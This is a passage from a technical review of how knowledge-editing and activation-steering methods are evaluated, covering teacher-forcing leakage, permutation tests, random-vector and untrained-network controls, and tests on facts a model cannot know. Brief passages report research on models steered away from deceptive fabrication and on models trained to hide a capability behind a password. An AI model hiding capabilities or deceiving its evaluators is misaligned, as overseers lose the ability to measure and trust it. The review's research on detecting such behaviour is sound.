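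The two tests differ in four ways. The free test puts an instruction such as "Please answer the question" before the question. The model writes its own answer instead of receiving the correct tokens. A language model judges the whole answer instead of counting matching tokens. And the answer ends where the model ends it, for instance at a full stop, not at the length of the gold answer. Yang and colleagues varied these choices on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 questions. Their results fit together into a path from one test to the other, with each column making one more change:

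| Method | Usual test | Instruction added | Model writes the answer | Judge marks it | Model decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |
| Average | 97.1 | 80.5 | 61.3 | 54.5 | 34.4 |

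Only two of the four changes remove leakage. Supplying the correct tokens and cutting the answer at the correct length both use the gold answer to shape the output, and dropping them lowers the score by 19 and 20 points. The change to the instruction makes the test more realistic and lowers the score by 17 points, and the change to the judge makes the marking stricter and lowers it by 7. When the changes are made in this order, leakage accounts for about 39 of the 63 points lost.

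That split depends on the order of the changes. Without the instruction, ending teacher forcing lowers scores by only 4 points on average, while letting the model decide when to stop lowers them by 61. Given the exact prompt used for editing, the edited models usually began with the right answer but often kept going. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Cutting off the answer inflated these scores at least as much as teacher forcing did, though teacher forcing gets most of the attention.

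Some of the drop in score under natural stopping may have causes other than the editing method. Models without chat training tend to keep writing after an answer even when unedited, and the Llama-3-8b used here seems to have been such a model. Putting the correct answer in the unedited model's prompt and scoring its replies the same way would show how much of the drop comes from the model and the test.

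GRACE applies an edit when the model's internal state is close enough to a stored one, and its score probably fell because the added instruction changed that state too much for a match. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to wrong information that follows a correct answer, but in their controlled tests with the instruction, GRACE scored 0.3% even when the tester cut off everything after the target's length. The 41.2% it still scored under teacher forcing is close to what unedited models get on ZsRE, so it may not reflect any successful editing.

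### A thousand edits in a row

In practice, people would want to correct many facts in one model. Yang and colleagues therefore made 1,000 edits one after another and tested the final model. For Llama-2-7b-chat on QAEdit, the results were:

| Method | Edited facts, usual test | Edited facts, free answer | Unrelated answers preserved, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 97.3% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
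| WISE | 80.2% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 37.0% | 1.5% | 100.0% |
| ROME | 11.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Free-answer accuracy averaged 9.3% across the three models. Yang and colleagues say this average excludes FT-M, but their figures give 9.3% only when FT-M is included. FT-M averaged 40.5% and the other methods about 3%. Even FT-M's result is poor, because the method destroyed most of the model's other answers.

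This collapse is mostly due to the edits themselves rather than leakage. Each edit damages the model and the damage accumulates, so ROME, MEMIT and MEND fail on the usual test as well. Leakage matters most for methods that still partly work after many edits. WISE, for example, scores 80% on the usual test, about four times its score in free answers.

### Testing practice in 2026

*BetaEdit* (2026) and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still define success as the target having the highest probability, without specifying whether the model has to write it unaided. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) keeps the standard measures so that readers can compare its results with earlier work. That is reasonable, but the paper could also report a free-answer score.

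*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports both teacher-forced and free-answer scores for AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME that restricts each edit to protect other stored facts. After a long series of edits, AlphaEdit's teacher-forced score was 91.2% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 98.6% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its free-answer score was 60.4% on Llama and 20.1% on Qwen. Teacher forcing, the usual test, can therefore inflate scores and also reverse which model an editing method appears to work better on. The paper's own method dropped much less, from 93.7% to 83.0% on Llama and from 95.8% to 77.2% on Qwen.

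In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 ZsRE facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also included the unedited model for comparison, which makes the scores easier to interpret.

| | Teacher forcing | Free answer, exact match | Free answer, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
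| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

AlphaEdit gained 50 points over the unedited model under teacher forcing and 60 by exact match, so teacher forcing, the usual test, inflated its final score but not its improvement. UltraEdit's gain, by contrast, fell from 44 points under teacher forcing to 23 with the judge. RLEdit scored lower with the judge than by exact match, which suggests that exact match did not account for text the model wrote after the answer.

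Reasoning before answering can also lead an edited model back to the old fact. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that edited reasoning models often produced the right next token and then reverted as they reasoned. *CRANE* (2026) uses the term "Spurious Success" for a similar mismatch in image-and-text models, where the edit counts as working under teacher forcing but the model's own reasoning contradicts it. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses a judge to score full answers and gives zero to one that states the edited fact and then retracts it, although a test that stopped at the end of the target would have passed it.

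### What to compare an edit with

The fairest baseline for an edit is putting the same fact in the prompt, since both give the model the same information. Ren and colleagues ran a version of this comparison with SCR, a method that looks up stored facts and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. They edited one ZsRE fact at a time in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, and a judge graded its free-form answers.

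| | Edited question | Paraphrased question | Consequences of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 42.0 | 18.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 24.0 | 8.9 |
| SCR (fact in the prompt) | 85.0 | 84.0 | 41.9 |

After the full series of edits, SCR scored 90% on the edited questions, AlphaEdit 46% and ROME 1%. Weight edits still have the advantage that the model runs no slower afterwards, whereas SCR has to search and read a longer prompt. SCR can also retrieve the wrong fact, so putting the correct fact directly into the prompt would give a stricter ceiling.

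Testing an edit on paraphrased questions shows whether it depends on the original wording. Yang and colleagues found that the average score on reworded QAEdit questions was 77.9% under the usual test but 35.1% in free answers, so most of the apparent success again disappears. AlphaEdit's drop from 43% to 24% in the table above suggests that nearly half of its successes depended on the original wording.

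An edit's consequences are a harder test because the editor never received them as targets. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so a model edited to place a landmark in a city won't necessarily name that landmark when asked about the city. Jung and colleagues tested questions that combine an edited fact with other facts. Llama edited with AlphaEdit answered 7.9% of them correctly. With their own method, it answered 18.4% correctly, compared with 83.0% on the edited facts themselves.

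Gu and colleagues asked models to choose between the old answer and the new one. The unedited model chose the new answer 33.7% of the time, and AlphaEdit raised this to 79.4%. RLEdit raised it only to 41.9%, although the model it edited could write the new answer to 72.5% of the questions. Gu and colleagues conclude that such edits change the model's output without changing its memory. A safer, narrower reading is that the edit doesn't carry over to a question that also displays the old answer.

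Negation is the simplest of these tests. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then prompted them with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models still answered "English", and all nine editing methods failed on such prompts. When the team used "is not English" as the edit, the models also answered "English" to the prompt without "not".

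ROME's update formula suggests why. "Darrieux" comes before "not" in the prompt, and the model's state at a token depends only on the text up to that point. The key is therefore identical in both prompts, so the edited layer returns the same value, which was optimized to produce "English". The later layers would have to combine that value with "not", but the search for $v_*$ included no prompts where "English" was the wrong continuation. Unedited models can also mishandle "not", so the right comparison is an unedited model given the new fact in its prompt and the same negated question.

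## Random directions, shuffled labels and untrained networks as controls

Steering may improve a model's answers simply by disturbing the model. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct away from making things up. Two vectors fitted to examples of deception made 97% and 86% of its fabricated answers honest, but random vectors did the same for 35% on average. The first two percentages are consistent with 28 and 25 answers out of 29, so they are imprecise, but the baseline is clearly closer to 35% than to zero. Some answers might also have changed without steering, because Luikham selected answers that were deceptive the first time, and a model that samples its words at random may answer honestly on a second try.

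Using random vectors is one kind of *null control*, which repeats the same procedure without the information of interest. Each kind removes something different, so each can rule out a different explanation.

| Control | Removes | Keeps | Can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Everything learned from the data | The size of the push | Any push of this size would do |
| Labels shuffled for fitting only | The link between answers and labels in the fitting data | The texts, the model's states and the way of computing the vector | Any vector built this way from these texts would do |
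| Labels shuffled throughout | The same link, in the final marking as well | The search over settings and any reuse of questions | The search found a lucky result |
| Untrained network | Everything the model learned | The architecture, the texts and the probe | The probe learned the task from the wording alone |
| Control task | The property of interest | A regularity that a probe could memorise | The probe memorised that regularity |

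### Repeating the procedure with permuted labels

A *permutation test* estimates how well a procedure would do if the labels carried no information. For an intervention on two-option questions, it could go like this:

1. Toss a coin for each question to decide whether to swap which option counts as correct.
2. Rerun every step that reads the labels, using the new ones. This includes fitting the vector, choosing the layer and strength, and marking the test.
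3. Record the gain over the unsteered model, marked with the same labels. A model that already knows many answers would beat scrambled labels without any intervention, so its raw accuracy is the wrong thing to compare.
4. Repeat this $B$ times and count the *exceedances*, the runs whose gain $T_b$ is at least as large as the real gain $T_{\text{obs}}$.

The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

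The extra 1 counts the real labelling. If the labels carry no information, the real result is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ results. If none of 99 reruns exceeds the real result, $p$ is 0.01.

Leaving out the 1 makes false positives more common. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that with 100 permutations and a 1% threshold, the shortcut gives false positives about 2% of the time. The error matters more when there are many tests. Testing 1,024 useless attention heads with 1,000 permutations each would give about one head a p-value of exactly zero. No correction for the number of tests could remove it, because any multiple of zero is still zero.

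Choosing the settings once with the real labels and permuting afterwards takes less computing than repeating the selection in step 2, but it can produce more false positives. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, tried this shortcut on simulated health studies with 40 participants and no real effect. With eight candidate models and a 5% threshold, it gave false positives in 24% of the studies (6 of 25), against 4% (1 of 25) when Alve repeated the selection. The exact rates are uncertain with so few studies, but the difference arises because the shortcut tests whether the selected model beats chance without accounting for its selection as the best of eight.

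When a procedure reports the best of many candidates, it should repeat the whole search for each permutation of the labels. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a search through many features of a model's activations for the one that differed most between two sets of texts. The largest difference was 31.55 with the real labels. It averaged 1.43 with shuffled labels, and none of 200 shuffles reached 31.55.

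A shuffled-label control also depends on which labels are shuffled together. In Alve's simulations, each participant supplied many readings, and tests that treated the readings as independent gave false positives in 70% to 80% of studies. On TruthfulQA, there should therefore be one coin toss per question, rather than one per reference answer, and near-duplicate questions should share a toss.

### One vector against three kinds of random vector

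In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used this approach to test a vector meant to keep Qwen3-14B truthful when a user is wrong. They computed the vector as the average difference between the model's states on paired responses, one that resisted the user's error and one that went along with it. They measured its effect as the change, in logits, in the model's preference for the better of two answers.

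Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled each vector until it had about the same effect on unrelated, neutral text:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{neutral}}\left[\text{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far steering moves the model's token probabilities, and is zero if they don't change. Every vector had a $\kappa$ between 0.09 and 0.11. Because only neutral text determined the steering strength, nobody could tune a vector to the behaviour it was supposed to change.

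They compared the real vector with 320 random vectors from each of three families. One family pointed in any direction at all. Another mixed the eight directions along which the model's states vary most. For the *sign-randomised* family, they took the real differences $d_i$ between paired responses and gave each a random sign before averaging:

$$v_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

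Reversing a sign is equivalent to swapping the labels on that pair, so this shuffles the labels used for fitting. The real vector had an average effect of 4.23.

| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Exceedances | Adjusted p | Cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0% |
| Eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 8% |
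| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25% |

Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so the vector passed against the first two families and narrowly failed against the sign-randomised one. It would have passed that test with two exceedances, or with four at the more common threshold of 0.05.

The vector failed more clearly on a second requirement, which covered the questions it affected worst. The seventh-lowest of its 128 effects was −1.5, where a negative value means that steering pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The vector did not beat any of the three control families on this measure.

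Random vectors that can point in any direction are a fairly weak control. They had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's. But across all three families, random vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 with the real one had 73% of its effect. Outperforming the unrestricted vectors is therefore evidence that direction matters, but not that this particular vector is the right one.

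### Why shuffled vectors can resemble the original

Suppose every pair of responses gave exactly the same difference $d$. Shuffling the labels would give each copy of $d$ a random sign, and the sum would be some multiple of $d$. After rescaling to the standard strength, the shuffled vector would be either the original or its exact reverse, so shuffling would have removed almost nothing.

Real differences vary, but they still share a component. If $u$ is the average difference scaled to length 1, the spread of the cosines between shuffled vectors and the original is roughly

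$$A = \frac{\text{rms}_i\,(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}_i\,\|d_i\|}$$

The root mean square (rms) is a kind of average size. $A$ compares the typical size of a difference along the average direction with its typical size overall. Using more pairs doesn't necessarily help, because the shared component and the rest of the shuffled vector both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and rescaling undoes the shrinkage.

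For the vector in the table, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation of the cosines was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for vectors in random directions. The four sign-randomised vectors that outperformed the original were all close to it in direction, with cosines of 0.80 or more. Luo and colleagues checked 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer and never found a standard deviation below 0.44, although all of these models came from the Qwen family.

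This overlap reduces the test's power but doesn't make it invalid. Power falls because a vector with a genuine effect has to outperform shuffled vectors that share most of that effect. A test is *valid* if it gives false positives no more often than its threshold allows. That depends on whether the two labels in each pair are interchangeable when the effect under test is absent, not on how similar the shuffled vectors are to the original. If a vector fails the test, the researchers haven't established a specific effect, but the failure isn't evidence that there is none.

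In the training pairs, the preferred response always began with "No" and the other with "Yes", so shuffling the labels also broke the link between label and opening word. If the vector had passed this control, a preference for "No" could have been the reason.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, also found that random directions were too weak a control. The study gave models a hint naming a wrong option, then tested whether a direction that encoded the hint influenced their explanations. In the model with the largest effect, this direction had a clearly larger effect than random ones matched to the geometry of the activations. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh treats this as a failed control. The cosine between the two directions would help to interpret this result, because a scrambled-label direction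 that resembled the original would share much of its effect.

### Testing the test

A failed test means little if no real effect could have passed it, so Luo and colleagues ran the same kind of test, including the requirement about the worst-affected items, on two other behaviours. One vector steered models towards French, which should be easy to detect, and the other towards less toxic text. They used 999 random vectors from each family and 512 test items.

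The French vector passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while the toxicity vector passed only in DeepSeek. So vectors can pass this test, although these runs shuffled the labels differently, with equal numbers of plus and minus signs in each block of 16 pairs.

None of the three passes was robust to a small departure from the assumption that labels are interchangeable. Luo and colleagues set $\Gamma$, the limit on this departure, to 1.10. On the usual definition, this allows odds of up to 1.10 to 1 in favour of one order of a pair, or a probability of up to 52.4%. A slight regularity in how the researchers wrote their pairs could produce a bias that large.

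They also built artificial vectors with a known degree of alignment with the direction that raised the behaviour score fastest. An alignment of 0.20 was enough to beat the 95th percentile of all three families, but 0.15 was not. The real vector's alignment was 0.154. If the comparison had been only with random vectors in any direction, an alignment of 0.07 would have been enough, even under the stricter rule of the main test. This calibration used only 100 random vectors per family, so it doesn't give the exact sensitivity of the main test, but it suggests that the shuffled comparison could easily miss a vector as well aligned as the real one.

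### Untrained networks

Probes need a different control because a probe can learn a task from text the model has barely processed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. The p-value formula is the same as before, with $B$ random networks in place of $B$ shuffles.

One experiment trained probes on the activations of BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 untrained copies of BERT. This is probably because random layers still pass on information about which words are present, and a probe can learn for itself that "awful" goes with bad reviews. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the untrained networks.

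A third experiment kept a model's trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, but passed them through random layers. Probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did significantly better by the end, so they had added or preserved some geographical information that random layers would have lost.

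Untrained networks would also be a better baseline than guessing for ITI's truth probes, because random layers can preserve the surface clues that Namjoo and colleagues found in TruthfulQA's answers. They are much less useful as a control for steering, because an untrained network writes gibberish and has no answers to improve.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure, and null controls help with only some of them:

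- **Estimation error.** The result depends on chance, for example on the random seed or on how many comparisons the researcher made.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A single direction may be a poor description of how a model represents truth.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** A researcher shows that a probe can read a property from the activations, then claims that the model uses it.

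Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null controls catch many mismatches, but neither solves non-identifiability. If a vector makes a model both more sceptical of false claims and more likely to say "no", we can't tell from its TruthfulQA score which change produced the result, no matter how many random vectors it beats. To separate them, we need new questions on which the two explanations predict different answers.

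### Control tasks for probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the concern that a probe might learn a task by itself. They studied probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

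| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the neural network can memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity could also change the ranking of layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

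Later researchers questioned the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argued that random labels create an unnatural task that rewards pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which requires less tuning of the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74% on the control task and so appeared the least selective, although other tests in the same paper had suggested the opposite. Activations contain the identity of the word, which determines its random label, so the method is wrong to assume that they contain no information about the labels.

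Control tasks remain useful when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which states from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control gave every position a random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than this second control's by an average of 0.28 in one of the two models tested and 0.26 in the other.

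The same idea could work for truth probes on TruthfulQA, where the shortcut might be an answer's opening word. A researcher could give each opening word a random label and check whether the probe learns these labels. They could then shuffle the true and false labels only among answers that open with the same word, to test whether the probe detects anything beyond the opening word.

### A vector fitted on leaked answers can pass

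Most of these controls test whether a direction is special, but leaked answers can make it special. A steering vector fitted on all of TruthfulQA and tested on the same questions should easily beat random directions. It should also beat vectors fitted to shuffled labels, provided that all the vectors are scored against the real gold answers, because only the real labels contain the test answers. The control removes the leak from the comparison vectors but not from the vector under test, so the leak makes the tested vector look better.

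Shuffling the labels throughout, as in the four steps above, is better at catching this because each rerun has the same chance to exploit questions it has already seen. It also catches a per-question oracle that forces the model to give the gold answer. The oracle scores 100% whichever answers count as correct, so its gain is just as large with shuffled labels and the p-value is close to 1. The same oracle would look excellent compared with random directions, which rarely force an answer.

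As Alve notes, even a full permutation test can't rule out clues in the inputs that correlate with the correct answers and so stand in for the labels. The output label in the study by Yuan and Vlachos is one such clue. The test also can't correct for choices a researcher made after seeing earlier results.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, show how a steering vector can beat random directions for the wrong reason. They used NormBank, a dataset that classes everyday behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then changed what the letters meant. The table shows how far the vectors moved four models towards the original letter and towards the original meaning, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

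| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Towards the original letter | Towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original letters, the vectors seem to change the model's judgement, and the comparison with random vectors does not contradict this. When the letters change meaning, the vectors still mostly push the model towards the old letter, and in two of these rows they push it slightly away from the intended meaning. The pattern depends on the task. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements, the vectors' effect followed the meaning more than the letter.

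Luo and colleagues ran a similar check with 64 facts, pairing each with one user who had it right and one who had it wrong. They tested two models with two scoring methods each. Steering raised the score for correcting the mistaken user in all four cases, but in three it also made the model less supportive of the user who was right. This looks more like a general tendency to disagree than a gain in truthfulness. Human raters saw a better result in DeepSeek's written answers. With steering, it stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to mistaken users and 3 points more often to users who were right.

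## Comparing questions the model can and cannot answer

Random vectors and shuffled labels test a method by changing the intervention. Another test keeps the intervention the same and compares questions whose answers are encoded in the model's weights with questions whose answers are not. If the method only helps the model output what its weights already encode, it should help only with the first group, whereas a method that supplies the answers should help with both.

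The quantity to report is the difference between the two gains:

$$D = G_{\text{known}} - G_{\text{unknown}}$$

Each gain is the accuracy with the intervention minus the accuracy without it, over all the questions in the group. If the intervention elicits knowledge the model already has, $D$ should be positive and $G_{\text{unknown}}$ close to zero. A lookup table of gold answers would instead give a negative $D$ and a large $G_{\text{unknown}}$. If the model already answers 90% of the known questions and none of the unknown ones, the table gains 10 points on the first group and 100 on the second, so $D$ is −90.

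Even perfect elicitation can produce a small gain on unknown questions. One reason is luck. If steering makes a model change its answer to a yes-or-no question that it always got wrong, the new answer is certain to be right. A new guess at the name of someone's spouse will almost never be. The other reason is imperfect sorting. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of "unknown" questions whose answers the model does know, $g$ the gain on those questions, and $c$ the gain from luck on the rest:

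$$G_{\text{unknown}} = \varepsilon g + (1-\varepsilon)\,c$$

If $g$ is 18 points, $c$ is 2 points, and the sorting is wrong for a fifth of the questions, then $G_{\text{unknown}}$ is 5.2 points even without a leak.

A positive $D$ doesn't rule out answer injection either, because a weak injection can produce one. Suppose a method looks up each gold answer and adds 3 to its logit. If the gold answer trails the top answer by 2 logits on known questions and by 8 on unknown ones, only the answers to known questions change. Raising the strength would expose this method, because adding 9 would also correct the answers to unknown questions.

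### Sorting errors by what the model knows

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, compared the two kinds of question on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, using TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They worked in four steps:

1. Ask each question six times after three worked examples, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. Only an exact match with the gold answer counts as correct.
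2. Call the fact known if all six answers are right and unknown if none are. Drop the 3% to 5% of questions in between.
3. Ask the known questions again with a different prompt and one worked example, and keep those that the model now gets wrong.
4. Steer the model as in Inference-Time Intervention, using 48 attention heads and the difference between average states on correct and wrong answers. Fit on 70% of the questions, tune on 10% and test on 20%.

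The new prompts included requests for help, personas, and a story about two students who only need to pass an exam. Some just asked for accuracy. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Models made this kind of error on between 4% and 14% of the known questions, depending on the model, dataset and prompt.

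The table shows the share of errors that steering corrected, averaged over four types of prompt.

| | Known | Unknown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 19.4% | 5.6% | 13.8 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 15.5% | 6.1% | 9.4 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 16.0% | 6.5% | 9.5 |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 10.5% | 5.3% | 5.2 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 16.9% | 3.6% | 13.3 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 18.4% | 5.2% | 13.2 |

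In their summary, Simhi and colleagues report that steering corrected up to 22% of errors on known facts and under 8% on unknown ones, although one combination reached 23%. Steering corrected a larger share of errors on known facts in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, which is too consistent to be luck. The smallest gap, 7.3% against 4.9%, could easily be luck on its own, since it amounts to about three answers out of 140.

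The team fitted one vector to errors on questions the model knows and another to errors on questions it doesn't know. The first vector compares right and wrong answers to known questions. The second compares right answers to familiar questions with wrong answers to unfamiliar ones, so it may mostly capture familiarity, which would be little help in correcting an answer. Applying the first vector to both groups would be a fairer test.

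The known errors may also have been easy to reverse. The model had answered these questions correctly under another prompt, so almost any disturbance might have corrected some of the errors. Simhi and colleagues did not test random vectors, which would show how many errors an arbitrary disturbance corrects.

These percentages also leave out the correct answers that steering spoiled. On known questions, it spoiled 1% to 7% of the correct answers, which far outnumbered the errors. For example, Mistral got 9.2% of the known questions wrong on Natural Questions with everyday requests for help. Steering corrected 23% of those errors, a gain of 2.1 points, but spoiled 4.1% of the other answers, a loss of 3.7 points. By the same calculation, steering every known question would have lowered accuracy in 23 of the 24 combinations, making $G_{\text{known}}$, as defined above, negative. The study shows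 that steering can sometimes bring back an answer the model knows, but returning to the original prompt would have corrected every one of these errors.

### The circular step

Simhi and colleagues assumed that steering elicits knowledge, rather than trying to prove it, and used the results to check how they had sorted the questions. If steering can only work where the model has the knowledge, a much larger effect on the "known" group suggests that the questions were sorted correctly. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) also makes this assumption, stating that steering vectors add no knowledge to a model.

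To show that steering elicits knowledge, a researcher has to argue in the other direction, starting from trusted groups of questions and concluding that steering works only where the model has the knowledge. Either argument is reasonable by itself, but the same results can't support both, because each argument's conclusion is a premise of the other.

One solution is to find evidence for the sorting that doesn't involve steering. There is plenty for the known group, because the model gave the right answer six times without help. The unknown group is much less certain, because a model that gives the right answer 10% of the time at the chosen temperature will miss it in all five samples 59% of the time. The classification also depends on the prompt. When Simhi and colleagues removed the worked examples, the classification agreed with the other versions only about 80% of the time.

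When steering fails to bring out a fact, that also doesn't show that the model lacks it. In every combination, more than three quarters of the known errors stayed wrong. For *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the capability was there. According to a forum summary of the paper, fine-tuning was the best way to bring it out without the password, and activation steering was not effective. Deliberately hidden capabilities may be harder to bring out than ordinary facts, but the result is a reason not to rely on steering to detect what a model knows.

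### Facts that no model could know

A stricter comparison would replace the doubtful "unknown" group with facts that the model can't possibly have learned. It could go like this:

1. Invent 400 people and check that nobody with those names appears in a web search.
2. Write a question about each, such as where the person was born, and draw the gold answer at random from a list of 20 cities.
3. Run the whole method as on a real benchmark, including any fitting, tuning and marking that uses gold answers.
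4. Compare the score with chance.

Drawing the answers at random matters because even an invented name contains clues. A model will guess that Giulia Bianchi was born in Italy, and such guesses would often be correct if a researcher picked plausible birthplaces.

A model that guesses from the list is right 5% of the time, and the standard deviation of its score on 400 questions is 1.1 points. A score of 8% would therefore be hard to explain by luck. Permuting the labels on real questions is similar, but the model may know many of the real answers, which complicates the baseline.

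Donoway and colleagues give the theory behind this control. If each label is an independent random draw from $k$ options, no amount of training can push the expected loss on new labels below

$$\log_2 k \text{ bits per question}$$

Identifying one of 20 equally likely cities takes 4.3 bits of information, and the model has none of it for invented people. A method fitted on 300 of these people should therefore score at chance on the other 100. If it reliably does better, the test answers have leaked into the procedure.

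Comparing results on questions the model can and cannot answer would expose a per-question oracle, because the oracle could score 100% even on questions about people who don't exist. It would also catch overlap between the fitting and test questions. When answers are several tokens long, it would reveal the partial credit a model gets when the tester shows it the start of the correct answer.

A method can pass this test and still have an inflated score on a real benchmark. For example, a method that always pushes the model towards "no" scores at chance when coin tosses determine the answers, even if it scores well on a benchmark where most answers are "no". Random answers also lack the surface clues found in TruthfulQA, so a vector that exploits those clues would not score above chance on this test.

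The invented people are also useful because the truthful reply to every question about them is "I don't know". If steering makes a model name a city more often, the model makes up more answers, even though its accuracy stays at chance. Scoring should therefore count correct cities and refusals separately.

Researchers can also do the reverse and plant a fact that the model certainly has. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. A second language model, called an activation oracle, received a fine-tuned model's activations and tried to name the word. It was not given the gold answer. Four oracles named the word correctly in 17% to 65% of attempts. Apart from lucky guesses, the correct answers had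 to come from the activations.

Scoring only the 20 possible words raised accuracy for all four models and more than doubled it in the best case. Torrielli and colleagues explain that in free text, generic words such as "secret" compete with the right one. The list removes that competition, but it also supplies information about the answer, since a random pick from it is right 5% of the time. An intervention and its baseline should therefore use the same candidate list.

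### Answers a model recognises but doesn't write

*Inside-Out* avoids relying on a handful of generated answers. It defines knowledge by ranking. Take a question, collect right and wrong candidate answers, and give each a score $S$. The model's knowledge is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{\#\{(a,\tilde a) : S(a) > S(\tilde a)\}}{\#\{(a,\tilde a)\}}$$

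The study compared how well two kinds of scores rank a right answer $a$ above a wrong answer $\tilde a$. One is based on the model's output probabilities, and the other comes from a probe on its internal states. If the probe ranks the answers better, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

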